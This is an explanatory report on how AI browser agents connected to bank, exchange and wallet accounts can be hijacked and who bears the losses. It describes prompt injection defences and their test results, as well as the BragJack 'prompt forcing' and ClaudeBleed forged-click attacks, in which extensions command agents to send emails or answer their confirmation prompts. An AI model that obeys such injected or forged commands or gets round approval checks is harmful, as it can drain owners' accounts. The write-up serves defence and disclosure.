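The simplest protection is to keep the agent off financial sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Claude for Chrome blocked some sensitive categories, including banking. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) reports that the extension has since become generally available, in August. Anthropic may have changed the list. Such a block would have stopped Mint Security's transfer if the bank was on the list. It would do less against Zenity's attacks on Claude, which went through email. A list of banks also may not include a crypto exchange.

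Chrome limits the agent to a set of sites for each task, which Google calls an Origin Set. Google explains that an agent able to act on any site could bypass site isolation. An agent summarising a news article doesn't need access to the bank's tab. But if the user asks it to pay an invoice from an email, it needs both the inbox and the bank, and a false invoice could still mislead it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

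Google also uses a separate model, the Critic, to review each action the agent proposes. If the Critic rejects an action, the agent has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Lee and colleagues tested a similar arrangement of their own in two open-source products. They also kept web content away from the part of the agent that makes the overall plan, as Nanobrowser already did.

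| | BrowserOS before | BrowserOS after | Nanobrowser before | Nanobrowser after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded | 89% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 20% | 14% | 27% | 29% |

The improvement is encouraging, but the injections were designed to trigger only one action, opening a web address. Longer attacks had already failed in the researchers' early trials, although Brave and Zenity succeeded with them on other products, which suggests that success depends heavily on who writes the injected text. The researchers adapted their injections to get past BrowserOS's existing protections, but apparently not to fool the reviewing model. The agents also completed less than a third of ordinary tasks even without the added protection, so the test gives little indication of how much that protection would interfere with ordinary tasks in a more capable product.

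Some agents ask the user before they act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which asked for approval before sensitive operations, with Comet, which continued on its own once started, though Comet may have changed since 2025. Approval works best when the dangerous action is obvious, such as a purchase. Reading an email with a login code looks harmless, and PointGuard AI notes that approval prompts did not reliably stop all of Zenity's attacks. Users also get tired of approving actions.

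Wang and colleagues propose a system, SOPGuard, that asks for the user's approval only when the agent tries to write information from one site on another. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the labels when the model summarises or rewrites the text. This prevented every leak in their tests and slowed the browser by about 2 to 6 per cent. It should also catch an account number that a blog comment tells the agent to enter at a bank. But a legitimate invoice payment would trigger the same request, and the user would have to tell the two apart.

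Users can avoid most of these problems by keeping their financial sessions out of the agent's browser. In the Washington tests, Atlas's agent used the user's logins only after the user switched on a "logged in" setting, which then stayed on. In other browsers, users can run the agent in a separate profile, which has its own cookies, and avoid logging in there to a bank, an exchange or the inbox that receives their codes. Users who want the agent to trade can connect it through the exchange's own integration, where the spend limits apply. A separate profile wouldn't have been enough with Comet before Perplexity's fix, because an agent that can read local files isn't confined to its profile.

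## Can other browser extensions take over the agent or the wallet?

An agent that ignored every malicious instruction on a web page could still follow instructions from another extension in the same browser. People install extensions to block adverts, check spelling or compare prices, and many of these can read and change any page the user opens, including an exchange's. Researchers have used a malicious extension to hijack the AI assistants in five products. In the known thefts, the thieves targeted wallets and exchange accounts directly, without going through an agent.

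### What an installed extension can do

An extension declares the permissions it needs, and the browser shows the user the broader ones before installation. One common permission lets the extension run code inside web pages, where it can read a balance, change the text, fill in a form or press a button. Another lets it block, redirect or alter the pages' network requests. According to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, ad blockers normally have both, so a hostile extension that asks for them doesn't stand out.

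The same-origin policy restricts websites, so it doesn't stop an extension from acting on sites the user has let it access. An extension that can run on an exchange's pages could place an order in the customer's logged-in session without an AI agent. The thief in the 2024 Binance case got much the same access using stolen cookies.

A hostile extension with access to one website can't normally act on others, but if it can command the agent, it can act wherever the agent can. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, warns that a privileged assistant could let attackers send commands to the core of the browser.

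Wallet extensions have somewhat better protection. Browsers don't normally let one extension change another's pages, such as the window in which a wallet asks for a signature. But a wallet has to accept requests from trading sites, and another extension may be able to change those sites and replace the recipient's address before the request reaches the wallet. The wallet would then show the thief's address, and the owner would have to notice that it was wrong. A threat summary from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists a campaign called Silent Swap that uses a malicious extension to hijack crypto transactions, presumably in a similar way.

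### BragJack

In September 2026, the security firm Forever Security published BragJack, an attack that lets a browser extension take control of the AI assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome. The user must already have installed the hostile extension. After that, the attack needs no clicks, according to the firm's results in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

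In all five assistants, a model on the vendor's servers chooses the actions, and a privileged component in the browser carries them out. That component accepts commands only from web pages the vendor controls. An extension can't send it commands directly, but it can change web pages. The researchers used this ability to run their own code in a trusted page, and the component carried out the code's commands as if they had come from the vendor.

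| Product | What the extension gained | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone, but no control of an agent | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, browsing history and screenshots | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control of the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 |
| Claude for Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 |

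Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. Both flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The consultancy Ankura (2026) writes that the vendors have patched the flaws, without naming individual flaws. But the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE entries and rest on Forever Security's own account, so there is less evidence that those flaws were fixed.

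The official severity ratings are a poor guide to the danger to someone with an exchange account. The Chrome flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw 4.2, yet only the Edge flaw let an extension make an agent act on websites. The Chrome flaw could still have cost the owner money, because an attacker who can read local files might find an exchange API key in a settings file.

The bounties are also a poor guide to how much access each flaw gave. Clubic attributes the differences in bounties to access, but the bounties for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude were $5,000, $900 and $600, even though the listed access was the same. The companies' bounty policies probably explain more of the gap.

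None of the published demonstrations moved money. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that, in the Comet demonstration, researchers made the agent open the test account's email, summarise the last five messages and send the summary to another address. Those messages could have included a login code for an exchange.

Forever Security calls its technique "prompt forcing". The hostile extension gives the agent a complete request through the channel meant for the user's own, whereas prompt injection hides text in a web page. Ankura points out that the model's protections therefore never treat the request as untrusted. Training a model to resist injected text won't help much against this technique.

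A model might still refuse to send someone's entire balance to an unknown address. But the extension can also send follow-up instructions, so it can answer a confirmation question like "Are you sure?" in the chat.

Lee and colleagues' attack also forged commands to the agent, but it first had to exploit a memory flaw in the browser. BragJack needs only an installed extension, which is probably easier for a criminal to arrange because people install extensions voluntarily.

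Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind, but that is only mildly reassuring because the agent carries out the harmful actions using its normal functions. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) notes that this may make the attack harder for security software to detect.

### Imitating the user's click

In April, the security firm LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's site claude.ai without checking who had put the script there. LayerX showed that an extension with no permissions could use Claude to send emails and share documents in the user's accounts. The firm called the flaw ClaudeBleed and described Claude as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged one tricks into misusing its access.

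In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer send Claude its own requests. Manifold Security then found that an extension could still start any of those tasks by faking the user's click on a button at claude.ai. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted the requests without restricting who could make them.

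None of the nine tasks places a trade or transfers money. Three are practice prompts, three use DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's email, latest document and calendar. By default, Claude still asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs without this approval, according to The Hacker News (2026).

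Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It later marked its internal report as resolved, but The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there. By 14 July, Anthropic had not released a fix or responded publicly. It had a reasonable case for treating the two reports as one problem, but that doesn't explain why it marked the problem as resolved while the flaw remained.

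Manifold also reported that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off all permission checks. Anthropic replied that only its own extension sets it, for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended. That is fair as long as no other flaw lets an outsider change the setting.

The forged click worked because the button was on a web page, claude.ai, where other extensions can run code. Claude's approval request still needed a real click, presumably because it appeared in Claude's own panel. An exchange's "Confirm order" button on an ordinary web page is exposed in the same way as the claude.ai button.

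Browsers mark clicks that come from a script, and Manifold proposed a one-line change to make Claude reject them. Claude's extension can enforce this check fairly well because other extensions can't rewrite its code. But if an exchange's page used the same check, a hostile extension might remove it, or show the user a harmless order so that their real click approves a bad one.

### Fake wallets and a bad update

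Criminals can also replace the wallet itself. Between April and June 2026, the computer maker HP caught a campaign that advertised an AI agent for trading crypto around the clock, but the download installed malware called Needle Stealer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, reports that the malware looked for seven wallet extensions, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom, and replaced any it found with a malicious copy. When the owner typed the password to unlock the wallet, the copy sent it to the thieves.

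The download contained a genuine program signed by Microsoft, which helped it pass Windows' reputation check. The program then loaded a malicious file included in the download. The malware ran on the computer itself, so the browser's separation between extensions didn't stop it. Pogorelec doesn't say how many people lost money.

The scam relied on people wanting an agent and didn't require a working one. People who want such an agent are also likely to have a wallet, and may expect to give a trading program broad access to their computer. HP advises people to keep wallet passwords and payments out of agent apps they can't verify.

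On 24 December 2025, attackers published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's browser extension through the wallet's own page in the Chrome Web Store. Users could lose their funds without installing anything new if they opened that version and logged in before 11:00 UTC on 26 December. Trust Wallet identified 2,520 emptied addresses and losses of about $8.5 million, an average of roughly $3,400 per address. The extension had around a million users, and an early estimate in Paganini (2025), *Trust Wallet warns users to update Chrome extension after $7M security loss*, put the losses at about $7 million.

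Trust Wallet traces the theft to a November attack on widely used software packages, which exposed its developers' secrets, including the extension's source code and the key for publishing updates. The attackers added their own code to an earlier version and uploaded it. The update passed Google's review, and the store released it automatically. The company's chief executive, Eowyn Chen, said the update had not gone through Trust Wallet's manual release process, according to The Hacker News (2025). That process did not protect customers because the store accepted the stolen key instead.

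A confirmation step in the extension would not have helped, because the malicious code could take the wallet data and make transactions without the user's approval. The incident did not affect Trust Wallet's mobile app. The company put a clean version of the extension in the store before announcing the incident publicly, so that customers could replace the malicious one immediately. Scammers soon set up fake compensation forms and support accounts.

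### Which remedies would have helped?

| Attack | Browser profile without other extensions | Separate device | Store review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension commands the agent or forges a click | Helps if the hostile extension isn't in that profile | Blocks only actions that need approval on the device | Helps if reviewers recognise the extension as hostile |
| Malware replaces the wallet | Doesn't help, because the malware runs outside the browser | Helps if the device holds the key | Doesn't help, because the copy doesn't come from the store |
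| Bad update to a real wallet | Doesn't help, because the wallet itself is hostile | Helps if the device holds the key | Reviewers approved Trust Wallet's bad update |

A separate browser profile is free and takes a few minutes to set up. Each profile has its own extensions, so an ad blocker in the everyday profile normally can't reach an exchange session in the separate one. But if the user signs in to both profiles with the same account, browser sync may install the same extensions in both.

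Some browsers separate the agent automatically. Brave gives its agent an isolated profile with its own cookies and storage, according to Wiz's 2025 year-end review of browser agents. This keeps the agent out of the user's existing logins, but a user who wants it to trade through a website has to log in to the exchange in that profile. The user should then keep every extension out of the profile except any wallet extension they need. They still have to trust updates to the agent and the wallet.

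A separate device protects against more of these attacks. EtherWorld, a crypto news site, says browser wallets are generally more exposed than mobile or hardware wallets. A malicious extension can't sign with a key held on a hardware wallet, but it can still mislead the owner, as the altered website did at Bybit.

Approval on a phone protects an exchange account only for the actions that require it. If the exchange requires approval for withdrawals but not for trades, a hostile extension can still use the account to buy a thief's worthless token. Scammers also target phones. HP found them emailing QR codes to get victims to open phishing pages on their phones, which usually have weaker protection than work computers.

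Store review can remove crude malware, but reviewers can't reject every extension that has the same permissions as an ad blocker. LayerX's attack needed no permissions, which the firm thinks would help such an extension pass review. In the Trust Wallet case, part of the harmful code was on a server whose name looked like the company's, so the reference to it may have seemed harmless.

A store could require the publisher to approve each wallet update a second time before release, with a credential kept apart from the developers' other secrets. This would take little effort and would probably have stopped the Trust Wallet update. Delaying all updates by a few days would also have helped, because people noticed the thefts within about a day. But a delay would leave users exposed to flaws that vendors had already fixed.

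Browser makers can address the problem more directly by keeping extensions out of the pages that command the agent. Chrome already bars extensions from some of its own pages, including its settings, and few people would need tools such as ad blockers in an AI assistant. Anthropic makes the Claude for Chrome extension but not the browser, so it can't block other extensions this way and has to verify every command that reaches Claude from a web page.

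Trail of Bits warns that many browsers with agents run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches, so even a good fix may reach users late. Borah (2026) points out in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that patching a bug doesn't reduce the agent's authority. Isolating the agent better also doesn't stop an extension from trading on the exchange's page by itself. To prevent that, the user has to keep the extension off the page, or the exchange has to ask for approval outside that page.

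## Who bears the loss, and which rules apply?

When an agent or an attacker moves money the owner didn't want moved, the platform's contract usually leaves the loss with the owner. Consumer law can override such a contract, but it protects bank and card payments much better than crypto trades.

### The contracts

In its documentation for agents, Coinbase declines to guarantee the accuracy of anything an agent does and makes the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising trades, transfers and account changes. The German crypto news site BTC-ECHO reports that Coinbase also warned at the launch of the ChatGPT plugin that agents can fail and that users bear full responsibility for their agents' trades.

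Revolut similarly expects users to review and approve every AI-generated order, and accepts no liability for losses from errors or missed trades, according to The Paypers (2026). But telling users to review every order doesn't stop an agent from placing one they haven't seen. Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, which cover wallets rather than exchange accounts, an agent is only a tool, and the person it acts for remains fully responsible.

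The owner's case for a refund depends on what caused the trade, even if the contract doesn't distinguish between causes. An owner who approved the order has a weak case, unless the confirmation card showed something different from what the exchange executed.

An owner who set a limit of $500 a day and never saw the individual orders has arguably accepted any orders that fit within it. Coinbase described the arrangement that way at launch: "You define the limits. Your agent executes within them." But if Coinbase executed a $700 order despite that limit, its own control would have failed, and the owner would have a much stronger claim.

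If an agent obeys an attacker, the contract may still make its owner pay for a trade they never agreed to. Coinbase's (2024) terms for security codes, including OAuth tokens, make the user responsible for all activity by anyone with access to the account information, "whether authorized or not". Coinbase may have replaced these terms since. Coinbase's *Base Account and Base App Terms of Service* make users responsible for all activity in their wallet account, even if they don't know about it. For services on the Base network, Coinbase also holds users responsible for anything signed with their private key.

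Insurance probably won't help either. Coinbase has crime insurance for part of the assets it stores, but the policy excludes losses from unauthorised access to a customer's account after the customer's own credentials are breached or lost. Losses from a key stolen from a settings file would seem to fall under that exclusion.

Coinbase has a separate agreement for accounts that people open through another company's app, which doesn't apply to ordinary coinbase.com accounts. Coinbase (2026) makes the app's provider the customer's legal agent, able to act on the customer's behalf. If the customer withdraws the provider's access and the provider is slow to process this, Coinbase accepts no liability for the delay. This would be harsh for someone trying to stop an AI agent during a bad run of trades.

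### What can be undone?

A bank or card company can often return a disputed payment because it keeps the accounts and has agreed procedures with other banks. An exchange also keeps its records, so it could technically reverse a trade. But the seller on the other side may be an innocent customer who has already spent the money. Binance gave this kind of reason for not reversing some of the Viacoin trades in 2018.

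Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, which execute far from the market price. These rules might help an owner whose agent paid $50 for a $5 share, but not one whose agent bought the wrong company's shares at the market price.

| Transaction | Who might undo it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The card company, after a dispute | The owner may have given the agent the card |
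| Bank transfer | The bank, if the owner didn't authorise it | The bank may argue that the owner did |
| Stock trade | The stock exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | A fair price for the wrong stock doesn't qualify |
| Crypto trade on an exchange | The exchange | The other trader may be innocent |
| Settled blockchain transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | The recipient may be a thief |

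The sender of a blockchain transfer can ask only the recipient to return the funds. The issuer of a token such as USDC can freeze it at a given address, but freezing doesn't return it to the victim. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the April version of Coinbase's user agreement added a warning for customers in Connecticut. The warning states that crypto transactions are irreversible, that losses from fraud or accidents may not be recoverable, and that any bond Coinbase maintains for customers may not cover all their losses.

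An agent's payments for data carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Coinbase notes that a successful payment doesn't guarantee that the provider returned usable data, so the owner can pay and get nothing.

A transfer from a bank can be reversed even after the account owner has spent the money on crypto. For example, if a payroll provider takes back wages deposited at Coinbase, Coinbase recovers the amount from the customer's account. If an agent has already spent $200 of those wages on a token now worth $50, the customer still owes the full $200 but has only the token.

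### US law on unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, limit what consumers can lose when someone takes money electronically from their bank account. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose everything taken after that period. A bank can't raise these limits by contract, even with a clause making the customer responsible for all activity.

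Under Regulation E, a transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's permission has ended. The official commentary says the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker given access goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

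How this applies to an AI agent is unsettled. A "person" in Regulation E can be a company but presumably not software. If a court treats the agent as the consumer's tool, it may conclude that the consumer started the transfer. If it treats the AI company as a person to whom the consumer gave access, the exclusion may apply. Either way, the consumer would probably bear the loss from the agent's own mistake.

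Attacks are harder to classify. Regulation E protects a consumer if a thief obtains the means of access through fraud or robbery, so an owner has a fairly good argument for protection if a thief steals their access token from an AI application. With prompt injection, the attacker never holds the token. The agent uses it with the owner's permission, but makes a payment that only the attacker wanted. A court could reasonably compare this to a theft, which would protect the owner, or to a family member who has been tricked, which would not.

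Credit cards have a separate $50 limit on the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct made that person seem authorised. A shop that receives a valid card from the cardholder's usual agent has reason to think the purchase is authorised. The cardholder can still ask for a refund for other reasons, such as goods that never arrived.

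How far the law covers crypto accounts is also unsettled. In 2023, a federal judge in New York held in *Rider v. Uphold* that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Act. In *Yuille v. Uphold*, another judge in the same court rejected a customer's claim because the account was for investment, while the Act covers accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that writes Regulation E, proposed in January 2025 to interpret the regulation as covering stablecoins and similar assets, but withdrew the proposal that May.

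Even if the Act covers an exchange account, it may not cover losses from a bad trade. Regulation E excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities or commodities through certain regulated firms. Exchanging dollars for bitcoin within one account also may not count as a transfer out of it. A claim under the Act therefore fits a drained wallet or bank account more naturally than an agent's purchase of a thief's token.

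Arbitration makes courts less likely to settle these questions soon. Coinbase's agreement for accounts opened through another company's app requires private arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. An arbitrator can order a refund, but the decision doesn't bind later courts.

### European payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires strong customer authentication when someone accesses a payment account online or starts an electronic payment. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication code must also match the amount and the recipient, so an agent that changes either one needs a new code.

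Positive Security thought this sort of second factor would have stopped an attacker from taking money through the bank's AI assistant. Banks can skip it for certain payments, including remote payments of up to €30 within a cumulative limit. The fake licence in Zscaler's test cost $3, well below that amount.

If a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card or other payment instrument, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

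A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, and the bank's record that someone entered the right code doesn't necessarily prove consent. If a browser agent reads a code from the owner's inbox and approves a transfer because of text on a web page, the owner can say that they never consented. The bank can reply that customers must take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials, and that giving an agent access to the inbox was grossly negligent. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so national courts could reach different answers.

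Under these payment rules, "funds" can include a token pegged to a single official currency, because the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) treats such tokens as electronic money. Bitcoin doesn't qualify, so an agent's transfer of USDC might get protection that its transfer of bitcoin would not.

MiCA also makes a company that holds crypto for customers liable if it loses their assets through an incident attributable to it, up to the assets' market value. This helps customers if thieves break into the exchange. But if a customer loses money because the exchange correctly executed an order from an agent with a valid token, the exchange will probably argue that the loss was unrelated to its custody of the assets.

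In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on a text revising the EU's payment rules. It would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone pretending to be the bank. It is unclear whether that rule would apply if the attacker deceived the customer's AI agent instead of the customer.

### Advice from a registered firm

US regulators treat a company that gives investment advice differently from a customer's own software. Coinbase launched the assistant Coinbase Advisor alongside Coinbase for Agents. The subsidiary that provides Coinbase Advisor is registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission and as a commodity trading adviser with the National Futures Association. A registered investment adviser must act in its clients' best interest. That doesn't guarantee good results, but a client can complain if the adviser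 recommends something unsuitable.

The subsidiary's registration doesn't cover Claude or ChatGPT when a customer connects one of them to the exchange. Two customers who get the same bad suggestion, one from the subsidiary's service and the other from a connected assistant, could therefore have quite different claims. Another open question is whether an AI company becomes an adviser when its general assistant chooses investments for a particular person.

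The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, has called for stronger safeguards against AI risks in financial services, according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*. The board can't make binding law, so its call doesn't determine who pays for an agent's bad trade.

### OpenAI's rule against trading plugins

Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin appears to break OpenAI's published rules. On 7 November, ten days before Coinbase announced the plugin, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibited plugins from enabling the "execution of money transfers, crypto transfers, or investment trades". The rule is in a list of fraudulent, deceptive or high-risk services, alongside fake IDs and identity theft. The Paypers reports that OpenAI still listed the ban when the plugin appeared, and that neither company had explained the apparent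 conflict.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) also bar apps from starting, executing or "otherwise facilitating" crypto transfers and investment transactions through OpenAI's services. The ban on facilitating makes it hard to argue that the plugin complies on the grounds that Coinbase executes the order on its own servers after the user clicks. OpenAI bars merchants from selling crypto through ChatGPT's shopping features as well.

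OpenAI probably knew what it was listing, since a Coinbase employee publicly thanked OpenAI's team for their work on the launch. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI made an exception for Coinbase. The developer terms allow written amendments, so the companies may have a separate agreement, or OpenAI may have been slow to update its public rules. OpenAI can still remove an app at any time for any reason, and under the terms, not enforcing a rule doesn't waive it. It's therefore risky for customers to build a trading strategy that depends on the plugin staying available.

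The developer terms also apply to custom connections that users create in ChatGPT's developer mode. A customer who adds an exchange's server this way may have created an "app". Read literally, the terms would then put that customer in breach of the trading ban and require them to cover OpenAI's costs if another party brought a claim over the connection. OpenAI may not have intended this for people trading their own money, but they still have a reason to prefer the official plugin.

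For that plugin, the terms make Coinbase responsible for its app and require it to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims. They cap OpenAI's liability under the agreement at $100, though the agreement is with developers, not ordinary ChatGPT users. A breach of the trading ban would be a matter between the two companies and wouldn't by itself entitle a customer to a refund.

### Who should pay?

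The platforms have a reasonable case for leaving losses with users. The user chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides how much money it can access. An exchange often can't see why an agent placed an order, and an order that looks foolish may be what the customer wanted. If exchanges refunded every bad trade, customers could take large risks, keep the profits and blame the agent for the losses.

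Refunds would also invite fraud. A customer could write the injected text themselves, let their agent buy a worthless token from a second account they controlled, then claim the money back. The exchange would have to distinguish this from a real attack, and much of the evidence would be in a chat log on the customer's computer.

Providers, however, design the safeguards and choose the defaults. Coinbase, for example, left agent orders uncapped by default. Making users "solely responsible" for reviewing trades assumes that review works, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Providers can also notice the same odd order in hundreds of accounts, while each owner sees only their own.

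Providers can also spread the cost across their customers. For example, if one customer in 1,000 lost $500 a year to attacks on agents, refunding them all would cost 50 cents per customer a year. But these losses may not be independent. One web page with injected instructions or a leak of access tokens could hit thousands of customers in the same hour, and insurers have little history for estimating how often that will happen.

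Dividing losses according to whose safeguards failed would be fairer. The exchange should pay if it executes an order above the limit, and the AI company should pay if thieves take tokens from its servers. An owner who connects their main account without limits has a weaker claim than one who used a small separate portfolio. Prompt injection is the hardest case because nobody can promise to prevent it. A capped refund, with the owner paying the first part of the loss, would be a sensible compromise because both sides would have a reason to limit the agent's access.
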